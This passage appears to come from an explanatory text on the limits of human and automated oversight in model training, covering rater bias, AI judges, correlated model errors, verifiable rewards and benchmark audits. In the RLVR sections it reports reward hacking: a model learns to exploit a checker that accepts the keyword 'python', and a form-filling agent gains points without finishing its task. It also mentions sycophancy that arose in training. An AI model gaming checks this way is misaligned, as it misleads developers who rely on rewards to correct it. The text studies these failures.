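Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and suggest a simple explanation for part of this success. On the exam questions, people may have answered for themselves when they knew the answer and trusted the model when they didn't. Suppose a person knows the answer to 30% of four-option questions and would score 47.5% by guessing the rest. If the model is right on 70% of questions of every kind, the pair will score $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.7 = 79\%$, which is higher than either would score alone, even though the person hasn't caught any of the model's mistakes. If the model improves to 95%, the pair will score 96.5%,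 only 1.5 points more than the model alone. The strategy also preserves the person's misconceptions, because they don't consult the model about things they think they know.

The conversations fit this explanation. People sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong, and they were most accurate when they sent none. But people may have talked longer about harder questions, which would produce the same pattern. The explanation doesn't work for the questions about stories, because people who hadn't read the story could rarely have known the answer beforehand.

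Sandwiching measures only errors that can be checked against an answer key. Participants know that the model may be wrong and that their task is to find the right answer, so they have a reason to check every question. Raters doing ordinary work have no such reason when they encounter an error they share with the model. The answer key may also contain the experts' own misconceptions, as TruthfulQA's may.

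### Research that confirms the wrong answer

In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave people much more time to check. They hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 two-option questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. For each question, participants first estimated the probability that each option was correct, then read an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right. After about 20 minutes of online research, they gave their final estimate. Half of the participants also received a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them evaluate its answer.

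GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Participants were right on 74% without the research list and 73% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On average, they would have done as well by accepting every GPT-4 answer and skipping the research.

The research was somewhat useful, since it raised people's confidence more when GPT-4 was right than when it was wrong, but it raised their confidence in both cases. This looks like *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. *Automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's answer and neglect evidence against it, may have contributed. Several participants said they concluded that the AI was right because they had found nothing to contradict it.

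The research lists were also mediocre. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 had answered wrongly, specialists judged only 39% of the suggestions likely to lead a non-expert towards the correct answer. A newer model would probably write better lists, but its mistakes would also be rarer and harder to find. The participants were laypeople working on specialist questions, so experts might have gained more from the same help.

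These results suggest that critiques could also mislead raters. A critique directs attention to a possible fault, whereas GPT-4's answer gave participants a conclusion to confirm. But if a critic reports no fault in a wrong answer, the rater may take that as confirmation that the answer is correct.

### A model in place of the rater

If people tend to defer to the model, a developer might let the model do the rating. Anthropic described the best-known version of this in *Constitutional AI* (2022). A model critiques and rewrites its own answers according to written principles, and the developer trains it to imitate the rewritten versions. A model then compares pairs of new answers using the principles. The developer trains the reward model on these choices instead of human ratings, and the rest of the training is the same as in RLHF.

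The critiques in that work were often inaccurate or overstated, but the rewritten answers were generally less harmful than the originals. This is encouraging for harms that a model can recognise, but it is weaker evidence about factual errors. A principle such as "prefer the more accurate answer" contains no information about whether learning styles exist, so the judge has to get that from its training data.

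Richter and colleagues' comparison of chatbots with educators suggests that AI assistance could help raters catch some myths. But Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) found in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that AI judges can also overlook errors that a user has already pointed out.

Researchers had a model insert errors into answers to 500 difficult questions, producing four wrong answers per question, each with a different kind of error. In one case, the model reversed a cause and its effect. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then revised each wrong answer twice, once with simulated user feedback explaining what to fix and once without. It fixed the error 95.6% of the time with the feedback and 86.3% without it.

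The researchers then picked out the 205 cases in which only the revision with feedback had fixed the error. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared the two revisions and chose the correct one only 54.6% of the time, with ties counted as failures. In a similar test with feedback from real conversations, it chose the revision that addressed the user's complaint only 34% of the time.

The figure from real conversations is doubtful because a model also labeled which revisions had dealt with the complaint, and its labels agreed only weakly with a human annotator's (0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Agreement was much higher for the inserted errors, at 0.81.

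The judge chose the correct answer about 97–99% of the time when the two answers differed only in the inserted error, but it did much worse when the revisions also differed in other ways. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found signs that it gave too much weight to style. An AI judge may therefore accept an error it could have recognised, much as the crowdworkers did when an answer sounded assertive. A developer who replaced raters with such a judge could lose corrections users had already supplied.

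### Do models make the same mistakes?

Using several models might help if they made different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do, using hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In one collection of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In another collection of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

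If a judge marks answers by comparing them with its own, its false positive rate is

$$P(\text{judge wrong} \mid \text{answer wrong}) \times P(\text{same wrong answer} \mid \text{both wrong})$$

Suppose a judge is wrong on half the questions that a model gets wrong. If they choose the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both get wrong, the judge will mark 30% of the model's errors as correct. If they each chose at random from three wrong answers, the judge would mark only 17% as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges of this kind consistently overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company.

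Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, looked at judges that assess written answers. They started from a measure called *error consistency*, which compares how often two models are both right or both wrong ($c_{\text{obs}}$) with how often this would happen by chance ($c_{\text{exp}}$):

$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

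Two models that are each 90% accurate would match on 82% of questions by chance. If they match on 91%, $k$ is 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to count different wrong answers as disagreement and to account for each model's confidence. They then had nine judges assess answers from 39 models. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for the models' accuracy (correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). In a separate comparison of 130 models, more capable models made more similar mistakes.

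Both studies may overstate the problem. If an answer key is wrong, good models will agree on the right answer and the researchers will count their agreement as a shared error. One wrong option is also often more plausible than the others, so even unrelated models would agree on wrong answers more often than random guessing would predict. Neither study compared the models' mistakes with people's. That comparison matters more for the circularity problem, because two models with identical errors could still help a rater who makes different ones.

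Choosing a judge from another company reduces the overlap, but it doesn't guarantee independence, because developers often train models on other models' output. Preference leakage is the tendency of a judge to favour a model trained on its own output or that of a related model. To measure it, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, trained copies of two small models on answers written by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 or Llama 3.3, then had the same three large models judge the copies against one another. If a small model wins 60% of comparisons when the judge is related and 40% when it isn't, its leakage score is 20%, because 60% is 20% higher than the average of the two rates, 50%.

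| Models that wrote the training answers and judged the results | Leakage score, Mistral-7B | Leakage score, Qwen-2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The effect isn't universal, since it nearly vanished for one pair of judges. For GPT-4o and Gemini with Mistral-7B, the effect fell from 23.6% to 8.9% when the judge was a different model from the same series. It was weakest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, and rewriting the answers to remove their distinctive style reduced it. So Li and colleagues seem to have measured mainly a shared preference for a writing style rather than shared factual errors. But a judge that favors a familiar style can still choose a false answer written in that style over a correct answer that is awkwardly written.

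A separate critic also seems to help. *ACT as Human* (2025) reports better results in labelling data when one model criticised another than when a model criticised itself.

### Raising an objection without believing it

As with automated red teaming, the assistant may have learned the same myths as the people it is meant to help. But it can still help a rater find an error that it makes itself. It can point out a possible problem and cite evidence, which the rater can check without trusting the assistant.

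Suppose a critic disputes learning styles in only 20% of its critiques. If the rater sees eight independent critiques, as in the experiment by Saunders and colleagues, the chance that at least one raises the objection is $1 - 0.8^8$, or 83%. If only 1% of critiques raise it, the chance falls to 8%. Showing several critiques will therefore usually reveal an objection that appears reasonably often in the critic's training text, even if most of the critiques accept the myth, but it will rarely help with a misconception that hardly anyone has challenged in writing.

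The rater then has to see the objection. Saunders and colleagues displayed critiques in order of predicted helpfulness, and CriticGPT's search procedure kept the one with the best combination of reward and length. The helpfulness and reward scores both came from models trained on people's ratings of critiques. A teacher who believes in learning styles would probably give a low rating to a critique that disputes them, so a critic trained on such ratings would learn to leave it out.

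Finally, the rater has to check the evidence well. This is easy when the evidence is a failed program test, but much harder when a teacher looks up learning styles and finds mostly favourable papers. After 20 minutes of reading, she could well be more confident in the myth. The critic would need to direct her to trials that compared lessons matched to students' learning styles with unmatched lessons, and explain why the favourable papers don't settle the question. None of the experiments on critiques or debate chose raters for holding a particular misconception, so nobody knows how often this would work.

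Debate ensures that the judge hears the objection, but only if someone asks whether the belief is true. A teacher who asks for materials for her visual learners hasn't asked whether such learners exist, and two models debating which worksheet is better might never raise that question. An AI judge doesn't have to persuade a rater, so it could correct a shared error immediately if it knew better than the raters, but if it didn't, no person would be left in the process to object.

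Disagreement between the model and the raters may therefore be more useful than either set of ratings alone. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) proposes that a model rate every answer and people rate only a sample, with more human ratings for the kinds of answers where the model predicts human ratings poorly. This design treats the human ratings as the standard, so if teachers endorsed the learning styles myth and the model rejected it, the design would correct the model's ratings to match the teachers'. A developer could instead treat the disagreement as a reason to look for independent evidence. This wouldn't help if the model and the teachers both endorsed the myth, because they wouldn't disagree.

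## Do checks that bypass human judgement break the circle?

For some questions, a program can settle who is right when a model and its raters disagree, while another opinion may not. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), the model proposes an answer, and a program compares it with an answer key, runs it against tests or checks it as a proof. No rater is involved, so a sound check can correct an error that every rater shares. But people usually write the checks, and many questions can't be checked this way.

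### How the training works

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, popularised the method with the models it describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For an early version, R1-Zero, the developers took a base model and skipped the usual training on example answers, because they suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit it. They gave it problems with known answers. The paper shows the model working on this one: if $a > 1$, what is the sum of the real solutions of

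$$\sqrt{a - \sqrt{a + x}} = x\,?$$

The correct sum of the solutions is $(\sqrt{4a-3}-1)/2$. A solver can wrongly get 0 by squaring both sides twice and adding up the four solutions of the resulting equation, because squaring can introduce false solutions. When $a = 3$, the four are 1, −2 and roughly 2.3 and −1.3, and only 1 satisfies the original equation. A hurried rater might accept 0 if the algebra looked tidy, but a program that compares the final answer with the key will reject it.

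In training, the model makes 16 attempts at each problem. A correct attempt earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. (DeepSeek also rewarded the model for laying out its answer in the requested format.) The training method then scores each attempt $i$ against the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Here $r_i$ is the attempt's reward and std is the standard deviation. Training makes attempts with positive scores more likely and attempts with negative scores less likely. If four of the 16 are correct, each correct attempt scores about 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, they all score zero, so the model learns nothing from the problem. Like training on ratings, this method can't correct an error that the model always makes.

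For programming, the check is a set of tests. Developers use SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software faults, to evaluate models, but such tests can also supply a training reward. One task concerns a function in a mathematics library that should list the numbers that, when raised to a given power and divided by a given number, leave a given remainder. When the function listed numbers whose fifth powers leave the same remainder as 289 when divided by 17, it omitted 0, although both 0 and 289 leave no remainder. The model receives a description of the fault and the existing code, but not the tests. It edits the function, then a program runs the tests, and the repair counts as correct only if it passes all of them.

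OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports on a task whose description mentioned only one fault, although its tests came from a programmer's update that had fixed three. Models often repaired the described fault correctly but still failed the tests.

Even so, the method works well when the checks are good. R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, well above the average human competitor. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for these tasks because it had found that models learn to exploit them. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that most open reasoning models relied on RLVR by 2026.

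### Do the gains reach questions that nobody can check?

If training on checkable problems made a model more careful in general, it might correct misconceptions on other subjects too. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested how far the gains carry over. They trained copies of a small base model, Qwen3-4B, on 5,000 prompts each, varying only the prompts and the source of the reward.

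| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Hard science questions (GPQA) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 71.6% | 43.4% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, checked answers | 79.8% | 43.4% | 64.2% |
| Questions from many fields, checked answers | 77.6% | 38.9% | 65.9% |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2% | 49.0% | 79.4% |

The last column shows how often an AI judge preferred the model's replies to those of an early version of GPT-4. Training on mathematics improved the model's conversation considerably, but training with a reward model based on preferences improved it more. The gap was wider on a second conversation test, where mathematics training scored 29.9% and the reward model 61.2%.

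These conversation scores measure what a judge prefers, so a reply that praised a teacher's plan for her visual learners could still do well. The science questions test factual accuracy more directly, and training on mathematics did not change the scores on them. The reward model also nearly matched the answer key on mathematics without access to the answers. Yin and colleagues suggest that it had learned something about correctness from people's preferences. That is plausible for mathematics, where raters have few popular false beliefs to pass on.

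*DeepSeek-R1* also reports that a version of the model trained first on a few thousand conversational examples answered 17.8% of short factual questions correctly. Further training on reasoning problems with checked answers raised this to 28.2%. But R1-Zero, which was trained without the conversational examples, scored 30.3%, so the reasoning training may have restored the model's access to facts it had already learned.

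There are also signs of harm. *FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that rewarding only final answers encourages overconfidence and unsound reasoning, which makes models invent more facts. The late rise in OLMo 3's sycophancy, described earlier, came during this kind of training. *TruthRL* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on factual questions reduced invented answers, but it relied on questions whose answers people already knew. None of these experiments measured whether training on checkable problems corrects popular misconceptions about uncheckable ones.

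DeepSeek went back to preferences for general requests. It trained a reward model on 66,000 comparisons in which an earlier DeepSeek model judged pairs of answers. It used this reward only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because longer use could lead the model being trained to exploit it.

### People still write the checks

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says the main advantage of RLVR is that it has no reward-model error. It argues that RLVR can then fail only if a model finds an answer that passes the check without being correct. *What Broke & Why* (2026) expresses less confidence, because a check can be exact and still measure the wrong thing. For instance, a model that fills in web forms may learn to collect points for completing fields without finishing the task.

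A check such as an answer key can be worse than a panel of raters at catching shared errors. Of the academics Newton and Miah surveyed, 42% rejected learning styles, so their ratings would contain some disagreement. If one of the other 58% wrote an answer key, the key would mark the myth as correct, and training would reward that answer every time.

Gupta and Joshi found that checks fail in different ways. Programs that compare mathematical answers almost never accept a wrong one, but they reject 7–14% of correct ones, often because of notation. For instance, a program may not recognise that 0.5 equals 1/2. Software tests accept wrong answers more often than these programs do. In one study, an automated attacker found a faulty repair that passed the tests on 28.5% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it tried.

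The pattern of the errors matters more than their number, as it did for strong students with weak teachers. When researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of mathematics problems, the trained model still scored 72%, compared with 76% with correct rewards. But when a checker wrongly accepted answers containing the keyword "python", the model learned to trigger the mistake, and its accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. A myth in an answer key is less likely to affect other answers, because the model can't use it to earn rewards on unrelated questions, but nothing in the reward will correct the model's answer to the question the myth concerns.

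Developers also cannot find such mistakes by studying the training record alone. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves this for a checker that accepts every correct answer. The checker gives the same verdicts whether all the answers it accepts are correct or some are wrong, so training produces the same record in both cases. Any alarm that relies only on that record would go off equally often with or without an error.

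Their remedy is to audit some of the accepted answers and use the results to adjust training. In an experiment with a language model, accuracy had been falling while the reward rose, and the adjustment reversed the decline. But an audit has to reveal whether an answer is correct, which a teacher who believes in learning styles couldn't determine by rereading the answer key.

Some developers now have models write the checks. *UI-Mate* (2026), which trains models to operate computer software, generates tasks together with programs that judge them. Each judging program must reject the starting state and accept a finished example. A program could do both and still check for the wrong thing, so a second stage tests whether it matches the instruction. That precaution seems necessary, since in one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, 61.9% of the tests that language models wrote to repair weak checks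 were defective.

### Who noticed the mistakes in the answer keys?

Human review had already missed faulty problems in SWE-bench Verified. In 2024, three experts independently reviewed each candidate problem to remove faulty ones, leaving a set of 500. OpenAI later ran its o3 model on these problems 64 times and picked out 138 that it didn't consistently solve. At least six engineers examined each one, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. Together, they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 problems, which is 16% of the whole set.

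Most of these faults would cause the tests to reject correct work. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the description didn't. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, so any repair that gave the function another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out. The engineers used the model's repeated failures to decide where to look, then judged whether the model or the test was at fault.

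AI systems did more of the work in the next audit, which covered SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI had recommended this benchmark as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter read the instructions, tests and models' attempts for 731 tasks and flagged 286. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks by running tests and inspecting the code. A researcher reviewed their findings and judged 200 tasks broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming an opinion before seeing the automated analysis, and judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of tasks overall were broken.

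Nobody on either team reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports that an independent audit of the whole set found 15–24% of tasks unsolvable. That figure isn't directly comparable, because it leaves out tests that are too easy.

Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the several hundred problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI. The original estimate was that 7% contained errors, according to Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. Models exposed some of these errors during ordinary testing. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that several models had wrongly been denied credit because of two faulty problems.

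In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid and planned a thorough human review. The corrected version followed in June, and *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original total.

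Models can therefore expose mistakes in checks that human experts wrote, at least where someone can confirm the mistake by running code or working through the mathematics. But a model's failures reveal only where it disagrees with the check. If o3 had shared a test writer's mistake, it would have passed the test, and the problem wouldn't have been among the 138.

The audit of SWE-bench Pro hints at the same weakness. Engineers found that tests letting incomplete work pass were the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, while the AI-assisted review found this in 4.1%. To notice such a fault, someone has to doubt a result that looks like success. If an answer key marked belief in learning styles as correct and the model gave that answer, the model would score full marks, and neither its score nor its answer would give anyone a reason to check.

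### How much human judgement remains?

The available checks depend on people to different degrees. This table ranks them roughly, from the most human judgement to the least.

| Check | What people still decide | How a shared error could survive |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved sources | What the sources claim and which ones to search | The sources repeat it |
| Answer key | The correct answer | The key's author believes it |
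| Software tests | Which cases to try and what result to expect | No test covers it, or a test expects the wrong result |
| Experiment | What to compare and measure | The design doesn't test the belief |
| Resolved forecast | The question and the rule for settling it | Nobody asks about it |
| Formal proof | The statement to prove and its definitions | The statement isn't the one intended |

Retrieval checks an AI's answers against text that humans wrote. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a scoring method that splits an answer into claims and searches a document store for four passages on each. A language model then decides whether the passages support the claim. This should catch an invented bookshop. It would be much less useful against false claims about learning styles, since about 91% of the papers that a health educator would find take a favourable view of them. If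 the four passages were drawn at random from those papers, all four would be favourable 69% of the time, and at least three would be 96% of the time. A developer could limit the search to well-designed trials, but would first need a reason to distrust the other papers.

Formal proofs leave much less to human judgement. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a program checks every step of a proof, so a model can establish results that no person knows. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports a test on 68 problems that were unsolved in August 2026. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, settled two of them, proving one conjecture and disproving another.

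However, a Lean proof establishes only the statement as written in Lean. Suppose someone translating a conjecture about whole numbers accidentally adds a condition that no number satisfies. The translated statement is then true simply because no number meets the condition, so a valid proof of it doesn't show whether the conjecture is true. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five collections of formal problems that found such empty statements, as well as statements that nobody could prove. In the Erdős test, an AI system had translated 18 of the 68 problems. Epoch's initial review found no errors, but its staff aren't Lean experts and were seeking additional review.

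Translating proofs into Lean also takes a lot of work. An OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it relied on a major result that Lean's library didn't yet contain. And a proof can't settle most human misconceptions, such as those about how children learn.

An experiment could break the circle, because its result might contradict everyone involved. But people choose the comparison, and a poor choice can fail to expose the myth, as in the trial described earlier whose control group had only text. Experiments are also slow. *DeepSeek-R1* mentions testing answers with real chemical or biological materials only as a future possibility.

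Developers can score a model's forecasts against the results of experiments that others are already running. For example, a model might predict whether pupils in a planned trial will learn substantially more when lessons match their learning styles. If it assigns this a probability of 80% and they don't, the logarithmic penalty used in pretraining is $-\ln 0.2$, or 1.61. With a forecast of 10%, the penalty would have been only 0.11. The model minimises its penalty here by matching how often the predicted result occurs, regardless of how many handbooks endorse the myth, whereas in pretraining it does so by matching how often authors endorse it. But the result may take years to arrive, and someone has to run the trial.

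### Questions without an outside check

It is hard to say what an outside check would measure for other questions, such as whether it is wrong to lie to a dying patient to comfort her, or which government deserves the most blame for the First World War. A developer could write an answer key for either question, but it would only record its author's view. Whether raters who share that view could be making an error depends on what "error" means for such questions.

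Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever people think of them. On this view, the many societies that once accepted slavery were mistaken in much the same sense as teachers who believe in learning styles. Today's raters may share moral errors that nobody has noticed, and no program or trial will expose them. If moral realists are right, the circularity problem is most serious for moral questions. People have sometimes corrected such errors by argument, for example by noticing that they condemned in one case what they excused in another, but an argument works only if it persuades the same people whose judgement is in doubt.

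Anti-realists deny that there are moral facts independent of people's attitudes or standards. They can still condemn slavery, but they don't think the condemnation reports such a fact. If they are right, a model that has learned raters' considered values hasn't missed some further truth. The main question is then whose values it learned. Strong optimisation can make a model side with even a narrow majority almost every time, which may be unfair to the minority without being inaccurate.

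Moral realists and their opponents can agree that some moral judgements contain mistakes. Raters may oppose a policy because they wrongly believe that it increases crime, and crime figures can help test that belief. The framing effect may also make raters' judgements inconsistent by their own standards. A developer can look for both faults without deciding whether moral realism is true. The dispute is about the disagreements that would remain after these faults were corrected, and measuring a model's accuracy could not settle it.

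More can be checked in history. Archives can show when a government ordered its army to mobilise, and a model that gives the wrong date has made an error on any view. Claims about causes are harder to check because nobody can rerun 1914 with one decision changed. Some hold that there is still a fact about what caused the First World War, so historians could all be wrong about it. Others hold that accounts of the war weigh causes by different standards, and that two accounts can conflict without either being mistaken. The first position seems stronger for claims about what happened and why, and the second for how to divide the blame, which is partly a moral question. If raters all learned one country's version at school, adding raters from elsewhere could reveal the disagreement, but their votes wouldn't show which version was right.
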